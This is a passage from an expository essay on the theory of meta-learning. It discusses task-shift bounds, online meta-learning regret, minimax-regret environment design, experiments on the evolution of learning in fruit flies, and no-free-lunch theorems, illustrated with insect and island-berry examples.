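Support alone doesn't determine how well the learner handles a new task either. The prior that stops at 15 cm rules out a species with a mean of 15.1 cm just as completely as one with a mean of 40 cm. But for the 15.1 cm species, the learner settles on a mean near 15 and loses less than 0.002 bits per specimen, which is negligible. The loss here depends on how far the new task is from the nearest one the learner allows. Several theorems handle task shift by starting with the guarantee for an unchanged task distribution and adding a penalty that grows with the difference between the old distribution and the new one.

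Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, introduced one such theory. They distinguish a source environment, which supplies the training tasks, from a target environment, which supplies the tasks the system faces in use. For example, a health app might train on one population of users and then serve another with different health profiles. They bound the gap between the system's training loss and its average loss on a new task from the target environment. In their bound on the average gap, the penalty is the KL divergence between the two environments' data distributions. In two further bounds, which hold with high probability, the penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of the tasks' probabilities under the two environments. These penalties can become infinite when one environment contains something that the other rules out, so they are closely related to the support requirement.

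Liu and colleagues use a different measure, the Wasserstein distance. If two distributions are two piles of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. The distance between two tasks is the least work needed to turn the data of one into the data of the other. The distance between two task distributions is then the least work needed to turn one into the other, with the distance between tasks as the distance travelled. By this measure, the distance from the training region to the region of long insects is 30 cm, because every species has to travel 30 cm.

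Their result is that, for any one predictor,

average loss on new tasks ≤ average loss on training tasks + C × distance

The constant C depends on how sharply the loss changes with the prediction, and on how sharply the prediction changes with the examples or the question. The data must lie within a bounded range, and neither change may be abrupt. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers meet the condition on predictions, under simplifying assumptions such as ignoring the order of the examples. Their proof multiplies the constant by a factor greater than one at each layer, so the bound may be too loose to be useful in practice for a deep network.

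The table compares the two ways of measuring a shift, with figures calculated from the insect example. The extra loss is for the learner with the normal prior.

| Change from the training region | Extra logarithmic loss | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Species average 20 cm | At most 8 bits in total | 10 cm |
| Species average 40 cm | At most 72 bits in total | 30 cm |
| Species average 40 cm, and individuals vary by 10 cm instead of 2 cm | About 15 bits per specimen, without end | 30 cm |

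The Wasserstein distance is the same in the last two rows because the extra spread moves some insects further and others less far, and the differences cancel almost exactly. The distance therefore doesn't reflect the change that most damages the learner's forecasts. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns losses such as squared error on a bounded range, and the estimate of the mean does hold up under the change. But no single number can measure how serious a task shift is, because that depends on what the learner has to get right.

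Liu and colleagues also give a version of the bound for a learner that sees only a few examples of each new task. It compares the trained predictor with the best available one for the new tasks. Some terms in the bound shrink as the number of training tasks grows, and others shrink as the learner sees more examples of each task, in training or in use. The penalty for task shift is a separate term that doesn't shrink with more training tasks or more examples.

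The bound is consistent with the insect example, where the error fell from 9.2 cm to 0.4 cm as more specimens came in, because it also has to cover predictors whose error stays large however many specimens they see. Suppose two networks are trained only on species with means between 5 and 15 cm, with plenty of specimens of each. One reports the average of the specimens, and the other does the same but never goes above 15 cm. They do about equally well in training, so an engineer who has one of them cannot tell which it is from the training results. In the new region, the first is right and the second is off by 25 cm. A theorem based only on the training results and the size of the shift therefore has to allow for the second network.

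### Why nobody can compute the penalty in advance

Each of these penalties compares the training tasks with future tasks, so computing it requires knowing the distribution of future tasks. Jose and colleagues state that the learner cannot evaluate its loss in the target environment because it does not know that environment's task distribution.

An engineer could wait for some new tasks and estimate the distance from them. But the estimate would come too late for those tasks, and it would help with later ones only if they come from the same distribution, which is premise 2 again. The estimate may also need a great many tasks. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the error in a task distribution estimated from T tasks shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/s), where s measures how complex the distribution is. If s is 10, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many tasks.

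Early tasks are still useful. Jose and colleagues allow part of the training set to come from the target environment and propose two ways of learning from the mixture. The simpler method minimizes a weighted average of the losses on source and target tasks. The other minimizes one of their bounds, and in their experiment it could do better when there were few tasks and examples. With more data, the two methods became the same.

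The bounds can also be used conditionally, before any new task arrives. A biologist who assumes that species in the next region will average no more than 5 cm longer can work out how bad the predictions could get. Assuming a limit on the change is weaker and easier to defend than assuming no change. For many real shifts, somebody may know enough to set such a limit, though past tasks cannot guarantee that it will hold.

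### Change between lifetimes and within them

Biologists have asked a similar question about animals. Evolution resembles the outer loop of meta-learning because it shapes an animal's ability to learn over many generations, and learning within the animal's life resembles the inner loop. Learning has drawbacks, so evolution should favour it only where the benefits outweigh them. It would not help in a world that never changed, where an animal could be born with the right behaviour, or in a completely unpredictable one, where there would be nothing to learn. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens proposed that the value of learning depends on when changes happen relative to an animal's lifespan. As *On the Evolution of Learning* summarizes the argument, learning has an advantage when events change between generations and are regular within one.

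Meta-learning works under the same conditions, with tasks in place of generations. Stephens's two timescales explain how a changing world can still suit a learner, and why "stable" means little without a stated period.

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, turned the idea into a model and tested it on fruit flies. The model has two quantities: how reliably an animal's own experience indicates the best action, and how reliably a fixed behaviour gives a good result. Hollis and Guillette (2011), in *Associative Learning in Insects*, summarize the prediction that learning should evolve only when the first quantity is greater than the second.

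This agrees with Bayes' rule. Suppose that orange is the better fruit to lay eggs on in 75% of generations, and that a fly's experience points to the better fruit 90% of the time. When experience points to pineapple, the odds in favour of pineapple are 0.9 × 0.25 to 0.1 × 0.75, or 3 to 1, so the fly should follow its experience. If experience is right only 60% of the time, the odds are 2 to 1 against pineapple, and the fly does better to stick with orange. The two strategies do equally well when experience is right 75% of the time, as often as the fixed preference is. The 75% is the prior, which evolution can build into the fly as an inborn preference.

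The experiment adapted a procedure by Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, described in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* (Kawecki 2010). In each generation, flies choose between an orange medium and a pineapple medium for laying eggs. At first, one of them contains quinine, which tastes bitter but has no smell. Three hours later, the flies get fresh media without quinine, and those that remember which fruit was bitter lay their eggs on the other. In Mery and Kawecki's own experiment, the next generation came from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. That fruit alternated between generations, so flies could choose well by using their experience but not by following an inborn preference. The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but all the selected populations evolved a strong learning response within about two dozen generations.

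Dunlap and Stephens varied how reliable experience was and how consistently one action was best. Over 30 generations of flies, learning evolved only where experience was more reliable than a fixed choice, as the model predicted.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the laboratory. Hollis and Guillette point out that a wide range of insects can learn, including antlion larvae, which sit and wait for prey and once seemed very unlikely to learn. They think the ability to learn comes with having a nervous system, and that models like this one may describe when evolution overrides it. In their review *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) note that the meaning of "change" varies markedly between models, and that few experiments have tested the theory directly.

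*How evolution learns to generalise* argues that natural selection can prepare organisms for new environments without foresight, as long as regularities in past environments also hold in the new ones. Consistent with this, Kawecki reports that the flies selected for learning about bitter fruit were also better at learning to avoid an odour that came with violent shaking. The odours, the punishment and the required behaviour were all different, but in both problems a smell predicted something unpleasant.

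Evolution can also fit a learner to particular features of its environment. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports a second experiment, in which some fly populations lived for 40 generations where smells were a reliable guide, and others where colours were. The first group became better at learning about smells than about colours, and the second became better at learning about colours. If the reliable signal then switched from smell to colour, the first group would be worse prepared than the second, even though both had evolved where learning was useful.

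## Guarantees for tasks that arrive in any order

Premise 1 of the relocation argument is that a learner's guarantee depends on the distribution that supplied its training tasks. The strongest formal reply comes from online meta-learning, where tasks arrive one after another and the learner improves its way of learning as it goes, with no separate training phase. The theorems hold for any sequence of tasks, even one an opponent picks to make the learner fail, so they don't require a stable task distribution.

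### Regret

No theorem can guarantee a low loss against such an opponent, so the theorems guarantee low regret instead. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best member of a comparison class, chosen in hindsight. Suppose a biologist predicts lengths of 10, 12 and 14 cm for three specimens that turn out to measure 12, 15 and 13 cm. The errors add up to 6 cm. The best single prediction for all three was 13 cm, which gives a total error of 3 cm, so the regret is 3 cm.

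An opponent can increase the biologist's errors by choosing erratic lengths, but then no single prediction does well either. This is why a limit on regret is possible. Take a simple rule that starts from some guess and moves it a fixed step of η cm towards each new specimen. Suppose that on one specimen the guess is off by a cm more than the best single prediction is. The next step then reduces the squared distance between the two by at least 2ηa − η². That squared distance starts at some value d² and cannot fall below zero, so over m specimens

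regret ≤ d²/(2η) + ηm/2

With a step of d/√m, the right-hand side is exactly d√m. If the starting guess is 1 cm from the best prediction, the regret over 100 specimens is at most 10 cm, or 0.1 cm per specimen. The argument uses no probabilities, so it holds whatever the lengths are.

The rule is a case of online gradient descent. The same reasoning works for any number of parameters if the loss is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl, with no separate dips. Schurz's method of weighting predictors by past success relies on the same kind of guarantee.

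### Refitting the starting point after every task

Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019) apply regret to whole tasks in *Online Meta-Learning*. In each round, the learner chooses starting weights and a task arrives. The learner then adjusts the weights with one step of gradient descent on a few examples, and its loss is measured after this adjustment. The comparison class is all fixed starting weights, adjusted in the same way on every task.

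If every task is a different sine curve, a single model fitted to all the data without the adjustment learns a flat line, which is wrong for every task. A good starting point may also be wrong for every task, but adjusting it by one step gives roughly the right curve.

Finn and colleagues' algorithm, "follow the meta leader", starts each task from the point that would have worked best on all the tasks so far. They prove that its total regret after T tasks is at most a constant times log T. The regret per task therefore shrinks towards zero, and the bound on it, ignoring the constant, falls from 0.23 after 10 tasks to 0.007 after 1,000. It shrinks because one more task can't move the best starting point far once many tasks have gone into it.

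The proof requires each task's loss to be smooth and strongly convex, like a bowl with no flat stretches, and the adjustment step to be small. The losses of deep networks do not have this shape, so the theorem does not cover the experiments Finn and colleagues ran with neural networks. In those experiments, a practical version of the method did better than standard online methods on image tasks.

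Even where the theorem applies, a learner can have low regret and still predict poorly. Suppose an opponent alternates between species that average 5 cm and 45 cm, and the adjustment moves the learner's estimate halfway from its starting point to the true average. The best fixed starting point is 25 cm, which gives estimates of 15 and 35 cm. The learner's regret per species goes to zero, but its estimates stay about 10 cm off.

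### How the spread of tasks enters

Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, object to this comparison for the same reason. They argue that matching the best starting point "may not be very meaningful" if even that one leads to bad results. They instead compare the learner with each task's own best parameters and average the regret over tasks. This standard is much harder to meet, and the average regret generally doesn't go to zero, because the learner has to find new parameters for each task.

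Their second paper, *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (2019), shows how large it is. The learner runs gradient descent within each task. Afterwards, it works out which fixed parameters would have been best for that task, and starts the next task from the average of all the best parameters so far. It also adjusts its step size to how far apart the tasks have turned out to be. For m steps per task, the average regret is roughly

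V√m + a term that fades as tasks accumulate

where V is the spread of the tasks' best parameters, measured like a standard deviation. The formula follows from the bound for a single task, with the average squared distance V² in place of d².

With m = 100, a spread of 0.1 gives an average regret of about 1 and a spread of 1 gives about 10, up to constants. The fading term is the extra regret from not knowing the best starting point and step size in advance. For a spread of 1, it is about 20% of the main term after 100 tasks and 2% after 10,000, up to constants and logarithms.

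In the original insect region, species averages had a standard deviation of 3 cm around 10 cm. The limit on regret per 100 specimens is then about 30 cm for a learner that starts each species at 10 cm, and 104 cm for one that starts each at zero. The learner gains this difference from earlier species because species resemble each other. An opponent can remove the gain by choosing species that have nothing in common. The theorem still holds, but V is then about as large as the whole range of possible parameters, and the guarantee is no better than for learning each task from scratch.

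Khodak and colleagues prove that on dissimilar tasks, their method does at most a constant factor worse than ordinary learning, so a learner that assumes similarity in this way risks little if the assumption is false.

A better method would not remove the need for the assumption. In the first of the two papers, Khodak and colleagues show that if there are at least three parameters and the tasks' best parameters can lie anywhere in a ball of diameter D, an opponent can force any learner to an average regret of at least D√m/4. For m = 100 steps and D = 1, this lower bound is 2.5.

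### When the best starting point moves

A fixed starting point is a poor choice if the tasks drift. Suppose species averages rise steadily from 10 to 40 cm over 300 species, with a spread of 1 cm around the trend. The spread around any fixed point is at least 8.7 cm, so with 100 specimens per species the limit on regret is about 87 cm. A starting point that follows the trend reduces this limit to about 10 cm, plus some additional regret from tracking the trend.

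Khodak and colleagues prove a bound of this second kind. The extra loss depends on the path length, which is the total distance the reference point travels, relative to the number of tasks. Here the path is 30 cm long, or 0.1 cm per species. A running average of all past species would adapt too slowly. After 100 species around 10 cm, it would need another 100 around 20 cm to reach 15 cm. With the step size in their theorem, the learner instead starts each task from the best parameters of the previous one, just as the recency heuristic that beat Google Flu Trends relied on the most recent week.

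The same rule does badly on the species that alternate between 5 and 45 cm, because it starts every species 40 cm from the right answer. A fixed start at 25 cm would be off by 20 cm. In their earlier paper, Khodak and colleagues also found that starting from the last task did worse than averaging on 812 text-classification tasks made from Wikipedia pages, especially with few examples per task. Choosing between the two rules therefore requires knowing something about how tasks change.

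When change is fast enough, no rule can guarantee that its regret per round will shrink. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) cites a result that, when the best action varies over time, the lowest regret any rule can guarantee over T rounds grows like T^(2/3) × (total variation)^(1/3). Guaranteed regret per round therefore goes to zero if the total variation stays limited, but not if the variation grows in proportion to T, because total regret then grows in proportion to T too.

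### Other kinds of similarity

Tasks can also be similar because they share a representation, even if their optimal parameters are far apart. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) contrasts learning such a representation with online meta-learning, which looks for a starting point close to every task's optimum. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning* (2025) lets an opponent choose the sequence of tasks as long as one representation suits them all. The insect example illustrated this shared structure with length and width.

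Li, Xu and Xie (2026), in *Meta-LinEXP3*, study bandit problems in which each option comes with a description and an opponent may change the losses from round to round. They compare tasks by the direction of their average loss vectors. Two tasks with the same direction have the same best policy, however far apart the vectors are. In a film recommendation test with 200 tasks, learning from earlier tasks reduced the total shortfall from the best available film by 15%, compared with starting afresh each time.

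Li and colleagues state that unrelated tasks may bring no gain, and that without predictable structure the total regret can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Their proofs let an opponent control the losses but assume that the descriptions of the options come from one distribution shared by all tasks, so the rest of the environment is stationary.

### Training for the worst case over a stated set

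Another way to avoid assuming a task distribution is to train for the worst task in a set. A designer often knows what could vary between tasks but not how frequently each variation occurs. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal among obstacles. The designer specifies that obstacles can stand anywhere, and the training method selects the layouts the agent practises on.

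Regret here means the difference between the best possible reward in a layout and the reward the agent gets. The method looks for the policy, or way of behaving, whose largest regret over all layouts is smallest. This rule is called minimax regret, and Savage proposed it for decisions without probabilities. The table uses invented rewards to show how it differs from two simpler rules.

| Layout | Share of random layouts | Reward of policy A | Reward of policy B |
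|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Maze | 1% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Goal walled in | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Policy A has the higher average reward, 0.98 against 0.89, so training on random layouts favours it even though it fails in every maze. Comparing the worst rewards doesn't separate the policies, because both get nothing when the goal is walled in. No policy could do better in that layout, so both have zero regret there. A's largest regret is 0.9, in the maze, and B's is 0.1, in the open room, so minimax regret selects B.

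Since nobody knows the best possible reward in each layout, Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. A network builds a layout and both agents try to solve it. The builder and the second agent earn the difference between the second agent's reward and the first's, while the first agent is trained to reduce it. An impossible layout earns the builder nothing. The builder does best with a layout that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, so the layouts get harder as the first agent improves.

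Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents in layouts designed by people. The agents solved the Labyrinth layout in 40% of trials and the Maze layout in 18%. Agents trained on random layouts solved neither, and agents trained against a builder rewarded only for their failures solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and Maze in 0%.

They also prove that minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and success and failure are clearly separated. Their training method is guaranteed to find a minimax-regret policy only if it reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) later developed an algorithm that provably converges, in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

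This kind of guarantee covers any change in how common the layouts are. If regret is at most 0.1 in every layout, its average is at most 0.1 under every distribution over them. But the set of layouts has to stay the same. If the designer listed only layouts with fixed walls, the guarantee doesn't cover an environment with moving ones. The designer no longer needs a prior but, in Savage's terms, still has to look before leaping, because somebody has to list the possibilities. The guarantee also has a drawback, since Policy B earns less than A in 98% of random layouts.

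### When any learner can succeed

All these guarantees assume something about how tasks are related or which ones can occur. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asks how little a learner can assume and still learn. An unknown rule assigns the correct answer to every input, and the inputs can arrive by any process. After seeing some inputs with their answers, the learner predicts the answers for the rest. It succeeds if, for every possible rule, its long-run average error goes to zero as the number of training examples grows.

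Hanneke proves that this is possible exactly when the process meets one condition. However we divide the possible inputs into regions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the long-run share of later inputs that fall in regions training has not yet reached must shrink to zero as training gets longer.

Every stationary process meets the condition, and so do some non-stationary ones. One of Hanneke's examples switches between two inputs, with each run about twice as long as everything before it. The share of each input therefore keeps swinging between more than two thirds and less than one third, but a learner has nothing left to learn once it has seen the answers for both inputs. A process that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on fails the condition, because each number can be a region of its own. The learner then can't use past answers to predict later ones unless it assumes something about the rule. Independent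 random draws from a fixed range of lengths meet the condition even though they may never repeat exactly, because training eventually reaches the regions where nearly all of them fall.

Learners can cope with more novelty if they keep receiving correct answers. *Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) proves that such learners can succeed exactly when, for every way of dividing the possible inputs into numbered regions, the number of regions visited grows more slowly than the number of inputs received. Suppose a process moves to a new input at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and repeats it in between. A learner that stops receiving answers will fail however long it trained, because eventually every input will be one it never saw in training. A learner that keeps receiving them needs to make only 20 mistakes in the first million steps.

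This theory assumes that the rule never changes. A changing rule can be written as a fixed one by adding the date to each input, but then each date can be its own region, so every input falls in a new region and both conditions fail. Both conditions also fail when new species keep arriving forever, each with 100 specimens. One input in a hundred is always the first specimen of a new species, so no learner can succeed for every possible rule. Meta-learning can still help with new species because it assumes that what is true of one species is related to what is true of others, so it does not try to cover every rule.

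Hanneke also proves that, with infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process allows this kind of learning, even as the data grow without limit. This supports premise 2, since past data cannot establish even this weak assumption about the future.

### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is false as a claim about all meta-learning. Khodak and colleagues bound regret without assuming a task distribution, and a minimax-regret policy has a guarantee that holds for every distribution over the designer's set. A more accurate premise would be that a learner benefits from past tasks only to the extent that later tasks have something in common with them. This revised premise still supports the weak conclusion that some assumption of stability remains.

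The strong conclusion, that moving the assumption to the task distribution gains nothing, is harder to defend. It depends on a stable task distribution being no more likely than stable data and no easier to check. Assuming that tasks have a small spread around a slowly moving point is weaker than assuming that their distribution is fixed. A learner can also measure the spread of the tasks it has completed, though not of future ones. If the tasks turn out to be unrelated, it does only a constant factor worse than if it had learned each one from scratch.

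This protection depends on updating the starting point after each task, which a network with fixed weights does not do. Suppose a learner's starting point and step size are set for species around 10 cm, then frozen, and the learner is used on the island where species average 20 cm. With 100 specimens per species, the limit on its average regret rises from 30 cm to about 200 cm and stays there no matter how many island species follow.

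## No-free-lunch theorems applied to learning to learn

No-free-lunch theorems imply that a record of past tasks, however long, cannot show whether later tasks will have something in common with them unless the learner assumes something beforehand. In 1996, David Wolpert proved the best-known of these theorems, which states that all learning algorithms have the same average error on unseen cases if every possible pattern in those cases counts equally. The same reasoning applies when whole tasks take the place of single cases.

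### Counting the unseen cases

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and found them all bad. Four possibilities remain for the other two: both are good, both are bad, only the first is good, or only the second is good. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one possibility, about one kind in two, and about neither in the last. Its average error is 1/2, the same as for tossing a coin.

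The six bad bowls make no difference because all four possibilities fit them equally well. In general, suppose there are n inputs and k labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then k^(n−m) rules fit the data, and for any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them, or one in k, assign it any given label. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights for all rules eliminates only those that conflict with the data. The rest keep equal weights, so every label remains equally likely for every unseen input.

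The theorem counts errors only on unseen inputs, because any learner can memorize the inputs it has seen. Most learning theory counts errors on both seen and unseen inputs, which is one reason its results can look more favourable.

The theorem also covers methods for choosing between algorithms. Cross-validation holds back part of the data, trains each candidate algorithm on the rest, and picks the one that best predicts the part held back. Anti-cross-validation does the same but picks the one that predicts worst. As Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), the two methods do equally well on average over all possible rules, although hardly any scientist would use anti-cross-validation.

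Anti-cross-validation can beat cross-validation when cards are drawn from a small deck. Suppose the deck has five red and five black cards, and the first four drawn are three red and one black. One algorithm predicts that every remaining card will be the colour it saw more often, and the other predicts the colour it saw less often. When each of the four cards is predicted from the other three, the first algorithm gets three right and the second gets one right. Cross-validation therefore picks the first algorithm and predicts red for the remaining six cards, but four of them are black. Anti-cross-validation picks the second algorithm and gets those four right. Cross-validation fails here because each red card drawn leaves fewer red cards in the deck.

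### Whole tasks as labels

Meta-learning also uses past results to choose a way of learning. Wolpert considers a version in which someone records how well various algorithms did on past problems and trains a model on these records to predict which will do best on the next one. Predicting the best algorithm is also a learning problem, so the theorem applies to it.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, turn this observation into a corollary called "Meta-No Free Lunch". They number the tasks and treat each task's complete rule as a single label. A learner that knows the rules of the first m tasks then has m labelled examples and must predict the label of task m + 1.

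The smallest interesting case has two inputs and two labels. Suppose a traveller visits four islands where red and blue berries grow. On each island, each colour is either edible or poisonous, so there are four possible rules. The traveller has learned that red berries are edible and blue ones poisonous on both of the first two islands. The third and fourth islands could each have any of the four rules, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 continuations.

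| Red berries on the third island | Blue berries on the third island | Continuations | Continuations left once the traveller finds that red is edible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible | Poisonous | 4 | 4 |
| Edible | Edible | 4 | 4 |
| Poisonous | Edible | 4 | 0 |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | 4 | 0 |

Each possible rule for the third island appears in four continuations, one for each possible rule on the fourth island. If all 16 continuations count equally, a traveller who expects the old rule to hold again has a one in four chance of being right, the same as for any other guess. The last column shows that an example from the new island doesn't help either. After learning that red is edible there, the traveller still has no reason to think blue is more likely to be edible than poisonous. These chances would be the same even after a hundred earlier islands with the same rule.

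In general, with N tasks there are k^((N−m)n) continuations, and each possible next task appears in k^((N−m−1)n) of them. The corollary's assumption that the learner knows every past task completely and without error favors the learner.

Giving all sequences of tasks equal weight is the same as drawing each island's rule independently, with all four rules equally likely. This task distribution is stable and meets the conditions of Baxter's theorem. But the only hypothesis space with a perfect solution for every island contains all four rules, and a learner using it has to test both berries on every island. So for meta-learning to help, the task distribution must not only be stable but also favour some tasks over others.

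Ebtekar and colleagues extend the argument to evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that gives one of 19 responses to each of 19 inputs. Each day brings a new input, and only creatures with the right response survive. After three days, all the survivors have responded correctly to three inputs, but if the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day, which is no better than chance. In this model, natural selection works like Bayes' rule with the original population as the prior, so it cannot create a useful bias from a uniform start. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a preference for short programs as the missing bias.

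### Average performance and head-to-head comparisons

The theorem seems to conflict with the regret guarantees of online learning, which hold for every sequence. Wolpert addresses this apparent conflict in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), a response to Schurz's claim that weighting predictors by their past success solves Hume's problem. Wolpert points out that, averaged over all sequences of zeros and ones, such a method still predicts correctly only half the time, like every other method.

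Both results are true, and they don't conflict because they compare different things. The no-free-lunch theorem compares algorithms by their average error over all worlds, while a regret guarantee compares two algorithms within the same world. Suppose there are 100 equally likely worlds, and a learner is wrong 51% of the time in 98 of them and 1% of the time in the other two. Its average error is 50%, the same as for random guessing. But its error is never more than one percentage point higher than that of guessing, and in two worlds it is 49 points lower.

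Wolpert accepts that such advantages exist and calls them "free lunches", but he denies that they solve Hume's problem, because conventional Bayesian decision theory considers only the average, and the averages are equal. This reply is weaker against someone who does not accept any probabilities over worlds, since they could reasonably prefer the learner that risks little and might gain a lot. Wolpert also notes that scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so guarantees for a method that updates after every observation have little bearing on how science works.

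The theorems imply that experience alone cannot justify an inductive bias. A learner can expect a bias that worked on every past task to work on the next one only if the learner already gave more weight to worlds where tasks resemble each other. This supports premise 2 of the relocation argument, that past tasks do not guarantee future ones.

The no-free-lunch theorems do not show that meta-learning fails in our world, because they average over all possible worlds and we live in only one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Wolpert's 1996 paper, in which he denies claiming that all algorithms are "equivalent in practice". He explains that some do better than others in the real world because real problems do not come from a uniform distribution. The theorems also do not favour Gigerenzer's heuristics over large neural networks, since both have the same average performance over all worlds.

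### The dispute over uniform weighting

Critics soon attacked the theorem's assumption that all possible worlds are equally likely, which few people believe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who observed that uniform weighting describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". In such a universe, the next label is as unpredictable as a coin toss, no matter how many examples a learner has seen. On this reading, the theorem shows only that all algorithms perform equally badly when there is nothing to learn.

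Giraud-Carrier and Provost (2005) proposed the weak assumption of machine learning, that the process presenting us with problems makes some more likely than others. Their strong assumption is that we also know this distribution at least roughly, even if we cannot state it. Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argued that real data have far more structure than we would expect if all problems were equally likely, and that neural networks favour similar structure. *Meta-Learning and Representation Learner* (El Bouchattaoui, 2020) applies this objection to meta-learning, stating that the no-free-lunch theorem is "not applicable" when the task distribution is non-uniform.

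The weak assumption is very plausible, but it doesn't help a learner choose what to predict. Suppose one traveller thinks that neighbouring islands tend to have the same rule, and gives the old rule a probability of 1/2 on the third island. Another thinks that they tend to differ, and gives it 1/10. Both travellers have non-uniform priors, but they make different predictions from the same two islands. Wolpert makes the general point that arguing that the real distribution is non-uniform, without saying in which way, establishes nothing about which algorithm to use.

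He supports the point with a second theorem, which averages over priors instead of worlds. For every prior that favours one rule on the third island, a matching prior favours another rule by the same amount. Averaged over all priors, each rule gets equal weight, so each algorithm does better than another under some priors and correspondingly worse under the rest. El Bouchattaoui's claim therefore needs the strong assumption that the learner's bias fits the task distribution it will meet, because a non-uniform distribution only makes success possible. The relocation argument concerns this same assumption.

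Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that every learner needs a bias, but they reject Wolpert's 1996 conclusion that all algorithms are equivalent until someone justifies a particular prior. They argue that averaging evenly over priors repeats the uniform assumption one level up, where a critic can raise the same objection. They think Wolpert himself must justify uniform weighting, and they see little reason to assign objective probabilities to possible worlds. In his more recent papers, Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and denies that it expresses a belief about the world.

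The meaning of equal weighting also depends on what is being weighted. The traveller could give equal weight to every possible mix of the four rules, instead of to every sequence. The probability of the old rule on the third island would then be (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 4) = 1/2, by the same reasoning that gives heads a probability of (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2) for a coin of unknown bias. Wolpert claims that Schurz favours a prior of this kind, and objects that statistical physics has succeeded by giving equal weight to patterns. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) replies that his method is not tied to any prior.

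The uniform prior is also extreme, because it amounts to certainty that tasks are unrelated. Suppose the traveller is almost sure of this but assigns a probability of one in a million to all islands sharing a single rule. Each further island with the same rule multiplies the odds of a shared rule by four. After 11 such islands the odds are about even, and after 15 they are more than 250 to 1 in its favour. So the traveller can learn the right pattern from experience after giving it only a tiny initial probability, but must single it out in advance. Fifteen islands can have more than a billion different sequences of rules, so nobody can give a probability of one in a million to each.

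Critics are therefore right that the theorem has little force against a learner with even a weak bias of the right kind, but they still have to explain where the bias comes from. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) draws the same distinction. It accepts that the specific theorems can lose their force under reasonable assumptions, but argues that their lesson is more general, because any procedure for deciding whether a formal framework is adequate is itself one more procedure.

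### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own solution is to give up on justifying a learning method for all worlds at once. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as a fixed function from data to predictions, but many standard methods also need a model as input, which is a set of candidate rules that the user chooses for the problem.

In the oatmeal example, the user might choose a model where taste depends only on temperature. It contains four rules: all bowls are good, all are bad, only hot ones are good, or only cold ones are good. Six bad bowls of different kinds must include both hot and cold ones, which leaves only the rule that all bowls are bad, so the last two kinds should be bad too. This prediction is certain if the model is right, but otherwise it may be wrong.

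For larger problems, a standard method is to pick the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Learning theory guarantees that, for a suitable model and enough data from a fixed source, this rule will do almost as well as the best rule in the model. Picking the rule with the most errors has no such guarantee. So there is a good reason to prefer the first method whatever the model is. Whether the model suits the problem is a separate question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this with the view of Norton and others that each inference rests on its own factual assumption.

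A user can also express a model as a preference among rules, without excluding any. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends flexible models of this kind, and gives a standard bound that shows how a guarantee depends on the preference. If the user gives each rule h a prior weight P(h) before seeing n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

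error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule that has a prior weight of 2^(−1000) and fits all the examples has an error of at most 19% on new data. But if the labels are coin tosses, all 2^10,000 ways to label 10,000 different inputs are equally likely. A rule that fits the labels will then typically have a prior weight of about 2^(−10,000) or less, and the bound rises to at least 59%, which is worse than guessing. The bound holds in both cases, but it is useful only when the user's prior suits the data.

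Baxter's version of meta-learning fits this account well, because his guarantee is relative to the family of hypothesis spaces given to the learner. A trained in-context learner is a harder case, because its bias is encoded in its fixed weights and nobody has stated it as a model. To justify relying on it for a new task, a user would have to state the assumption behind its predictions, for instance that the task resembles those in training, and then give reasons to believe that this holds for the task at hand. Model-relative justification therefore answers the general sceptic, but premise 2 still has to be addressed separately for each application.

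### A limit that needs no uniform weighting

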